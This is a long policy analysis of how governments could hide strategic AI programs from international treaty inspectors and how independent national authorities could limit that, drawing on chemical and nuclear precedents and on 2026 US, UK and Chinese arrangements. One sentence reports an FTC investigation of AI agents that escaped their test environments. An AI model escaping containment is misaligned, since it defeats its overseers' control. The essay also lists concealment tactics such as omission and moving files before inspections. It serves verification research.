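# How a government could shield strategic AI programs from international inspectors, and how inspectors could check it

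## What a national authority does, and why AI raises the risk of concealment

A national authority is the government office that declares a country's activities under an arms-control treaty and deals with the treaty's inspectors. Companies and laboratories report to this office, the office reports to an international inspectorate, and inspectors go through the office to visit sites. Governments have worked this way for decades in the chemical and nuclear fields, and they may do the same with AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model.

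If the notice goes to the host government, the inspectorate first gets its information from an office that answers to that government. If the government regards its AI programs as vital to national security, it has a motive to *shield* them. Shielding means keeping an activity from inspectors by exclusion, omission, understatement or obstruction, and some of it is lawful.

### From a chemical plant to an inspectorate

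The best-documented model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), formally the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (1993), in force since 1997. Its Article VII requires every member state to name a national authority as its point of contact with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. According to the OPCW, each state decides the size, structure and mandate of its authority, which may be one or two officials in a ministry or a standalone agency. Britain's authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In the United States, the State Department is the national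 authority, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects companies' forms and escorts the inspectors.

A US plant that made 500 tonnes of acetone in 2025 has to declare its production and is open to inspection. Acetone is on none of the CWC's three schedules, the lists of chemicals under special control, but it belongs to a broad class of carbon compounds called discrete organic chemicals, and these rules apply to any site that synthesises more than 200 tonnes of them in a year. The plant sends its figures to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US government combines them with everyone else's and sends the result to the OPCW by 31 March, 90 days after the year ends. The OPCW also receives the plant's own details because the plant is a declared facility. Firms that fall below the thresholds and only import or export are included in national totals,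 as BIS's *Part 710* explains.

The Technical Secretariat then picks sites to visit. For a plant of this kind, it gives the US authority at least 120 hours' notice, according to the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. The authority then has six hours, or as soon as possible after that, to tell the owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 716* sets out the next steps. The plant has four hours to consent; otherwise, BIS seeks a warrant. BIS can also send an advance team to help the plant prepare. The visit opens with a briefing of at most three hours on the layout, the processes and the boundary of the declared area. Inspectors then look over feed lines, reaction vessels, storage and waste handling, interview staff, and read records going back to the start of the previous calendar year. They may take samples. They aim in particular to confirm that nobody on the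 site is making a Schedule 1 chemical, the category that includes nerve agents. Within 24 hours of finishing, they review written preliminary findings with the plant and its government escorts.

In that sequence, the government collects the figures, learns of the visit before the plant does, and passes the records to the inspectors. The leader of its escort team decides whether a request to see a building or a document is reasonable, and later gives the official comments on the findings. Inspectors cannot see export-controlled military technology unless the US government authorises its release. These roles do little harm when the chemical is acetone, because the government has no reason to lie about it.

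Nuclear safeguards rely on a similar office. Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons, must maintain a "state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material". This system is an office or a group of people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons & Nuclear Security* (2011) as whoever the state has formally designated to keep track of nuclear material and deal with the agency. According to an IAEA article, the idea in 1970 was that a national organisation would lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

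The IAEA has one advantage over the OPCW in that it can track uranium and plutonium by mass. A state's records should balance, and inspectors check them against their own measurements, as NEI Magazine describes. Chemistry does not lend itself to this kind of accounting, according to Ralf Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, describes most of its checking as closer to risk assessment and spot checks. AI would fall somewhere between the two, because inspectors can count chips, but the calculations the chips perform leave no material to measure.

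### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is *correct* if it accurately describes what it lists, and *complete* if it lists everything it should. The IAEA tries to verify both. Each requires different evidence, and routine inspections mostly provide evidence of correctness.

In the UK in 2025, 66 organisations declared production of discrete organic chemicals, and the OPCW inspected three such sites. Even if inspectors had gone to all 66 and found every figure correct, a 67th plant missing from the list would have had no chance of a visit. The listed sites would be about equally likely to pass whether the state hid nothing or hid one plant and reported honestly on the others, so the result should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that a hidden plant exists. An analyst who put that chance at 20 percent before the 66 visits should put it near 20 percent afterwards.

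Inspecting declared sites could reveal a little about undeclared ones. US plants must show inspectors records of declared chemicals and feedstocks moving in and out, and a delivery to an unknown address would be a lead. An accurate list of sites might also suggest that the government is honest, though a government hiding something elsewhere would have good reason to keep its declared sites in order.

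Trends in the list don't help on their own either. The number of British organisations declaring discrete organic chemicals fell from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025. This is no reason to suspect Britain, since plants close and output falls below the threshold. But in a less credible country, the same decline could mean that producers had stopped reporting, and nobody could tell the difference from the count alone.

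India's law, as reproduced by Indian Kanoon, gives the national authority the task of checking declarations for completeness as well as accuracy. This can catch a plant that a careless company failed to declare, but it doesn't help when the government itself wants the plant left out. For that case, the CWC provides challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site at another state's request. The IAEA has "complementary access" under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access, mainly so it can look for undeclared activity.

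### Four forms of shielding

If an AI agreement required states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a government could keep work away from inspectors in four ways.

| Form | AI example | Resulting declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful exclusion | The treaty exempts defence ministry sites, and the government moves a large training run into one. | Correct and complete on paper |
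| Omission | An intelligence agency runs a 40,000-unit cluster that appears on no list. | Incomplete |
| Understatement | The government lists a data center but reports 15,000 units where 60,000 are running. | Incorrect |
| Obstruction or delay | Officials hold inspectors at the gate for a ten-day secrecy review while operators move the files. | Impossible to judge |

Excluding facilities from inspection has respectable precedents. The recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian facilities they open to the IAEA. The US chemical regulations exempt facilities belonging to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency that tells the national authority it wants to be excluded. That exemption covers only the rules for industry, and the United States must still meet its treaty obligations to the OPCW at government sites. An AI inspection regime that copied the domestic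 exemption without the treaty obligations would have a very large gap in coverage.

When people speak of cheating, they usually mean omission. The standard case is Syria's former government, which filed a chemical declaration whose discrepancies were still under examination after the government fell, according to a UK statement.

In practice, exclusion and omission are hard to distinguish when a definition is loose. Trapp reports that the CWC entered into force with unresolved questions about what counted as a former weapons development facility, and that states made different declarations because they answered those questions differently. A state that left a site off its list could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had read the treaty in good faith. "Cluster" and "training run" leave at least as much room for interpretation. Ten buildings with 9,000 units each, joined by fast cable, might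 count as one declarable cluster or none.

Delay is also hard to interpret because most of it is innocent. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states with activities to declare for 2024, of which 21 missed the deadline. Belgium was a day late and Kuwait a year late. In the treaty's first years, the United States was slow to pass its implementing law and submit its industry declaration, and at the end of 1999 almost a third of all states' initial declarations were still outstanding. The OPCW treated many such lapses as deficiencies in implementation and offered help, since an accusation of non-compliance would have caused political trouble. This was a sensible way to build up weak administrations, but it also means that a government delaying on purpose looks for many months like one that is short of staff.

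Advance notice of an inspection also makes concealment easier at a data center than at a chemical plant. Five days' notice is tolerable at a chemical plant because vessels stay in place and residues linger, but data center operators can stop a job, delete its intermediate files and start an innocuous one in an afternoon.

### How AI differs from commercial chemicals

The plainest difference between chemical weapons and AI is the motive to conceal. States that join the CWC give up chemical weapons altogether, so an honest member has no offensive program to protect, and an ordinary solvent plant matters far more to its owner than to the military. No state has renounced frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that major powers increasingly treat it as a national security priority. Military use is already under way. Xinhua's *UN chief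 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that algorithms reportedly shape decisions from intelligence gathering to target selection, and that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring. An AI agreement would probably leave governments with lawful military programs, and therefore lawful secrets, some of them in buildings that inspectors need to see.

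The small number of AI firms helps both inspectors and a government trying to hide a program. Britain's authority deals with hundreds of organisations over chemicals. In AI, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, only a few companies have the computing power to develop frontier models, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors therefore have fewer places to watch, but the government has fewer executives to persuade to stay silent, and each firm it hides is a larger share of the industry. Omitting one developer out of five could leave out most of what the agreement was meant to cover, whereas omitting one plant out of 66 would be a small error.

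Civilian and military work also share equipment in chemistry. At plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which have both weapons and commercial uses, inspectors assess how easily the owner could convert the equipment. But a laboratory can detect a forbidden chemical in a sample. In AI, the same chips can train a translation model one day and a targeting model the next, and the difference lies in data and code, which inspectors cannot see by walking between the racks. Even the tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that the Board discusses cannot show what a computation was for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that many agreements are verifiable, though some only after heavy investment in new infrastructure.

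Inspections also carry a risk of theft. A competitor who learned a chemical plant's catalyst or yield from an inspector would still have to build the plant. But the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the finished product. Inspectors could do much of their work without access to weights. However, the Board warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, might reveal other strategic information. A government can therefore give a sincere security reason for refusing almost any request, and one with something to hide can give the same reason.

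The shared equipment seems the most serious of these differences, because an inspector may stand in front of the forbidden activity and be unable to recognise it. The other differences are less new, since governments had strong motives to hide things before AI, and inspectors have worked around trade secrets for decades.

Chemical inspections are sensitive too. Chemical firms have secrets worth stealing, and the Convention requires the Technical Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion and follow an annex on confidentiality. Articles III to V also require states to declare their own chemical weapons and weapons plants, open them to systematic inspection and destroy them. Inspectors also visit defence sites. Two of Britain's five inspections in 2025 took place at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, and by 2014 the OPCW had made 30 visits to former British weapons production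 facilities.

A state's AI program should therefore be compared with a state's weapons program, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. Systematic inspection under Articles IV and V starts from what the state has declared, and it winds down because a complying state destroys what it might have wanted to hide. But inspectors under an AI agreement would keep returning to programs that were still running and improving.

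### What exists in December 2026

No AI treaty with inspections is known to exist. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

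Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promise outside testing "where appropriate", without specifying who decides when it is. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign, and that the French group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement. Neither the UN appeal nor the Paris Call creates an inspectorate or requires governments to declare any data centers.

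## Judging the authority's independence when its government both regulates and sponsors AI

Inspectors can find out who has authority over the officials who submit a declaration, even though they can't tell whether those officials are honest. They can learn most of this by asking four questions, whose answers are usually in public law or a published budget.

| Question | Answer that suggests independence | Answer that suggests dependence |
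|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authority's head, and who can dismiss them? | The head has a fixed term, and the law limits the grounds for dismissal | A president or minister picks the head and can dismiss them at will |
| Who pays for the office? | Parliament funds it directly, or it lives on a levy set by law | It depends each year on a ministry that funds or uses AI |
| May it publish findings, or report to the inspectorate, against its own government? | It has a legal right to do so without clearance | Every statement goes through the ministry |
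| Does its parent ministry gain when national AI firms succeed? | The ministry has no part in AI growth | The ministry subsidises the firms, buys from them or promotes their exports |

The right to report matters most for exposing shielding, because an office that isn't allowed to contradict its government can't reveal what the government hides, however secure its head's job is. The other three answers help predict whether officials would use the right if they had it.

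They also affect how much an analyst should learn from the authority's silence. Take again a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site. Suppose a well-protected authority would find and report such a site half the time, and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 11 percent. If a captive office would report the site just one time in twenty, its silence lowers the chance only to about 19 percent. This difference is the reason to ask the four questions, though the inputs are invented and nobody has measured them for a real authority.

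### The Atomic Energy Commission and its split

The United States once had a single agency that both promoted and regulated a strategic technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the country's nuclear program after the Second World War, when atomic energy was a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies. The AEC then had three jobs, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later inherited its safety work: to continue the weapons program, to promote private use of atomic energy, and to protect the public from its hazards.

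These jobs conflicted because stricter safety rules made reactors more expensive, and the AEC's leaders had orders to get reactors built. During the 1960s, more and more critics said that the rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 the criticism was so strong that Congress decided to abolish the agency. The NRC recounts that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the two jobs separated. The supporters presumably saw that safety assurances from an agency promoting nuclear power no longer convinced people.

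President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. The act split the AEC into the NRC and an Energy Research and Development Administration, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. Both new agencies opened in January 1975, and the research administration became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The split fixed the conflict in civilian safety because the people who reviewed a reactor's design no longer worked for an agency whose success depended on selling reactors. The NRC's appointment rules are also fairly good, at least on paper. The president nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the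 president had given no cause. An inspectorate therefore has to examine how a government treats its independent officials as well as the statute.

The weapons program went to the research administration and then to the Department of Energy, along with the job of developing new energy technology. Congress confined the NRC to civilian nuclear activity, so the officials who built warheads continued to supervise the safety of their own plants. The public dispute had been about power stations near people's homes, and Congress could settle it without affecting military secrecy.

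Congress later sent outsiders into those plants by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board's members and staff hold security clearances and advise the energy secretary on safety, but the secretary can reject their recommendations. Their work shows that outsiders can examine a weapons program without giving away its secrets. However, they examine it for safety, and they report to the government that owns it.

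An AI authority built on the 1974 model would have the same gap in oversight. Its assurances about commercial data centers might be reliable, but it could give none about military ones, because the law would bar its staff from inspecting them.

### The United States

The US government has not named an authority for an AI agreement, but several bodies already do parts of the job domestically. A president who needed an authority quickly would probably build on one of them.

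The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the firms should police themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join.

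On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These auditors would be of little use to an inspectorate. The company hires them, and they report to a committee of its own board. They may still do good work on their task under the accord, which is to assess whether a company's controls on its models are effective. But nobody has asked them to check whether the government has left a data center off a list.

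A task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force handles the government's side of the accord. Trump chose its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair, and the others are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan reports that when they were appointed, the task force had no statutory authority or budget and answered to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

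The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build the system through which companies report breaches and other incidents, and that Clayton will help run a working group on the accord.

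This is close to the worst case under the independence test. The president picks the leaders, they have no separate money, and they report to the White House. On the question of who gains, Basu (2026) observes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Clayton and Michael also speak for major users of the technology. In June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum that told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the memorandum also gave the director of national intelligence, among others, the task of helping companies secure their data centers. An official with that task would have reason to hesitate before telling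 foreign inspectors where the data centers are.

Intelligence officials also decide which models receive the government's closest attention. Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

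A secret threshold would be a serious defect in an AI agreement. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was missing from the list because it fell below the threshold or because somebody wanted it left out. The NSA has a reason for keeping its threshold secret, since adversaries could use a published benchmark of offensive skill as a target. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting chips or computing power, which states can define in public.

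The Commerce Department looks like a more natural place for the authority. Its Bureau of Industry and Security already handles chemical inspections, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests advanced models. But the June order gives Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft did not give Commerce even that role.

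The center's record on publication is also thin. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company. When the department gave the center its present name in June 2025, it also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and an international inspection could easily look like such regulation.

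Commerce is a large sponsor too. In 2022 Congress gave it $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, and the department ran the program from NIST, which also houses the testing center. In 2025 the government turned some of its chip subsidies into a shareholding in Intel. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes two further orders from July 2025, one to speed up the building of AI data centers and one to create a program for exporting American AI systems. Commerce is also responsible for the export program. So the department that would probably host the inspectors helps pay for the chips and sell the finished systems abroad.

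### The United Kingdom and China

Britain gives these jobs to a single department. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and publishes some of the results, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The same department is responsible for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a January 2025 plan to expand public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030. It is also responsible for a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back British AI. In July 2025 the department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centers and security research with the institute.

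Britain has no single AI regulator. A 2023 white paper left regulation to existing bodies, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data and Ofcom for online safety. Both are more independent of ministers than the institute. Ofcom, for instance, is funded largely by fees from the firms it regulates. But the science secretary's department sponsors both, so one minister has an interest in AI's funding, its testing and much of its regulation.

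Britain need not repeat this pattern in an AI authority. When Parliament made the Office for Nuclear Regulation a separate public corporation in 2014, the government made the Department for Work and Pensions its sponsor, a department with no reactors to promote. The nuclear office can also inspect safety at the sites that make British warheads, though it has no authority over the warheads' design. An AI authority sponsored by a department with no AI programs to promote would pass the fourth question with almost no difficulty.

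In China, regulators and sponsors write the rules together. Seven bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They included the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead regulator for public AI services; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the ministries responsible for science and for industry. The measures commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and include articles on encouraging innovation and sharing computing power.

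China's AI regulators and sponsors both answer to the Communist Party's leadership. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The science ministry serves as the office of the party's science and technology commission, created in 2023. In a speech to a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for a whole-nation effort towards self-reliance in AI and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in the third phase of China's national chip fund, which started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan.

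Chinese practice in other treaties suggests that China would place an AI authority in or under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry contains the office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also supervises the China Atomic Energy Authority, which deals with the IAEA and is another name for the state administration of the defence industry. An AI authority there would answer to officials responsible for both the growth of the AI industry and much of the country's arms production.

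In Britain, the United States and China, the likely authority fails the fourth question, and none of the three governments has given an AI office a clear right to report against it to an international body. But British and American officials who hide a site risk exposure by legislators, courts and reporters, while Chinese officials face much weaker checks of that kind. A British or American authority's assurances therefore probably deserve somewhat more trust, though all three governments have kept large weapons programs secret for years at a time.

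### What a sponsor can do that a detached regulator can't

A ministry that has spent billions on a national AI program has a reason to shield it from inspectors, since it could lose out if they slow the program down or rivals learn from the visit. Its officials can often do this without lying outright, by using loose definitions and replying slowly.

There is also a serious case for letting a sponsor act as the authority. A sponsor knows where the chips are because it helped pay for them or approved the power supply. It employs people who can tell a training cluster from an ordinary cloud service, and companies respond to its inquiries. A small office in the foreign ministry lacks these advantages and may file a wrong declaration in good faith because a company misled it. The AEC's critics never complained that its staff knew too little about reactors, and the NRC took over much of the AEC's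 regulatory staff in 1975.

Legal power is another reason for the authority to be close to its government. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review under the June order leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A government that can do that can also make a company admit inspectors, while a detached regulator without such backing would need the company's consent.

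The conflict of interest matters more when the government itself wants to hide a data center, because it can use its records and its leverage over companies to do so. It knows exactly which site to leave out and which executives to call. When a company is hiding a data center from its own government, the same records and leverage make the sponsor the better ally for inspectors.

It seems sensible to have the sponsor compile the declaration and another office sign it. The signing office would need its own technical staff, access to the sponsor's grant and licensing records, and the right to attach a dissent that goes to the inspectorate unedited. This would catch careless errors and some dishonest ones. Inspectors would still need to make their own measurements, because a government could give both offices the same false records.

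### Independent of companies, but not of the government

People often call a regulator independent if industry hasn't captured it, but an inspectorate also needs to know whether the regulator would report its own government's projects. The American task force does rather well by the first standard. Stan reports that its leaders have warned AI companies that they will not tolerate late notification of incidents. One of them, Ferguson, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the Federal Trade Commission over AI agents that escaped their test environments. These actions don't show whether the same officials would report a cluster that belonged to the Pentagon.

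The features that make an office independent of companies can make it more dependent on the state. Public funding means it doesn't rely on industry fees, but gives the treasury influence over it. Security clearances let its staff check a company's account of secret work, but also make it a crime for them to repeat what they learn. The accord's auditors have the opposite problem, because their pay comes from the companies rather than the government.

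Suppose an American company trains a model for an intelligence agency on a cluster with the computing power of 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the White House decides not to declare it. The external auditor may lack the clearance to learn of it, and even with clearance would report to the company's board. The Commerce Department can forbid the testing center to disclose it. The task force's chair is the president's chief intelligence official, who may have approved the contract. All three could be competent and free of the company's influence and still not tell the inspectorate about it.

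Some offices can examine secret work without answering to the ministers who run it. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can end it early. The office audits the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, and it gets its budget through Parliament. The office would pass most of the test. But it reports to Parliament, and reporting a secret site to an international body would be a much larger step that no major power seems likely to take soon.

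A smaller right might be easier to win. The treaty could require the authority to report, for each period, how many sites its own government had barred it from checking, without naming or describing them. If the authority reported three, inspectors would know very little about the sites, but they would know that the declaration was incomplete or unverified in three places. The government could still hide other sites from the authority, and the count would omit them.

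## How defence contracts and nationalisation could move AI labs out of inspectors' reach

A private AI lab leaves more evidence of its work than a ministry does, because it sells products, raises money from investors, rents data centers and employs people who later join competitors. Inspectors could use this evidence to check what a government declares about the lab. But a government can bring the lab's work under its secrecy rules by contract, by legal order or by taking over the company. The table lists the main ties between a state and a lab, from loosest to closest.

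| Tie | What becomes secret | What an inspector could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | What officials ask the model and how much they use it | The lab's sites and chips, and usually the price |
| Contract for military versions | Military training data, test results and some contract terms | The lab's commercial sites and the existence of the contract |
| Work on classified networks | What the model does there and who uses it, and perhaps the number of chips | The building, its power supply and the site where the lab trained the model |
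| Compulsory powers | Sometimes the order itself, and the work it covers | Chips that stay in place, and sudden gaps in a lab's publications |
| Part ownership | Little beyond what officials and directors discuss | Almost everything, unless another tie applies |
| Full nationalisation | Potentially everything inside the fence | Land, power, cooling, chip deliveries and old declarations |

Closer ties between a government and an AI lab don't always mean more secrecy. A government may own a tenth of a lab without having classified any of its work, and a government that only rents a model can still hide all its uses of that model.

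### What the Pentagon has bought

The US Defense Department already has the first three ties with frontier labs. Its staff use versions of commercial models for unclassified work on its general portal, GenAI.mil. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). This arrangement would hide very little from an inspector looking for large training runs, because the companies presumably did most of the training at commercial sites, for all their customers.

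The contracts for military versions began in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI. A news outlet later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting to logistics and intelligence. The companies promised to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions and threats. Later versions of the contracts added products, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and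 corporate confidentiality.

These sums are small for frontier AI. If a lab spent the whole $200 million renting Nvidia H100 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would get about 100 million chip-hours, enough to run roughly 11,400 chips for a year. That is barely above the 10,000-chip threshold in the earlier example of an AI agreement, and much of the money presumably pays for staff. So the 2025 contracts could not by themselves have paid for a secret frontier program, though they created channels through which a larger program could grow.

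AI companies' classified work expanded in 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their technology on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Two months later, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the contracts' limits on misuse. Warren sits on the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces, and if she can't get the terms, a foreign inspector has little chance of getting them.

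OpenAI's contract gives some idea of what such terms contain. In an amendment dated 27 February 2026, which The Intercept obtained, the company agreed to place engineers with the military, including with combatant commands. The amendment's "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both parties say that this request came from a draft and that the final contract has no such provision, but outsiders can't check this because of the redactions.

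Putting a model on a classified network means copying its weights onto machines behind the security barrier. Inspectors could still visit the site where the lab trained the model, but they would lose track of the copy. Military staff might only ask the copy questions, or might train it further on secret data. If the machines together exceeded an agreement's threshold, the government would have to declare them or invoke a national-security exclusion. The Pentagon already has rules for keeping contractors' sites out of nuclear inspections, and could write similar ones for AI.

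### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was deeply involved in this work until it refused a contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the appeals court's opinion. The company had loosened its rules for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

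On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The determination also covers contractors who work on the department's systems, so a company could lose more business than its own contract with the department.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the government on the other. The majority held that the department had ample support for finding a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

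On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to its petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The trade association CCIA also objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that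 it probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is evidence that a lab can resist. Anthropic kept its limits, won one of its two cases and stayed close enough to the administration to sign the White House Accord four days after losing the other. But the Pentagon did not need Anthropic's consent for long. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, as saying on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several suppliers, the department can replace any that objects.

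Companies and their staff will probably resist less when a government wants a data center kept secret. Anthropic was free to turn down a contract, as any company is, but an engineer who tells inspectors about a classified cluster could go to prison, and the engineer's employer could lose its clearances and its sales. Other executives have also seen the consequences of publicly disagreeing with the Pentagon, and some will avoid doing so.

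The lawsuit did help outsiders in one way, because the court's opinion made the contract terms and much of the timeline public. An inspector could learn more about military use of Claude from the lawsuit than from any declaration a government is likely to file.

### Research that became sensitive after it was done

A government can make a lab's work secret without a defence contract. In the autumn of 2026, US officials began treating a line of commercial research as a security matter after the labs had produced results.

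*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic stopped in October and Google and OpenAI in November, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had stopped.

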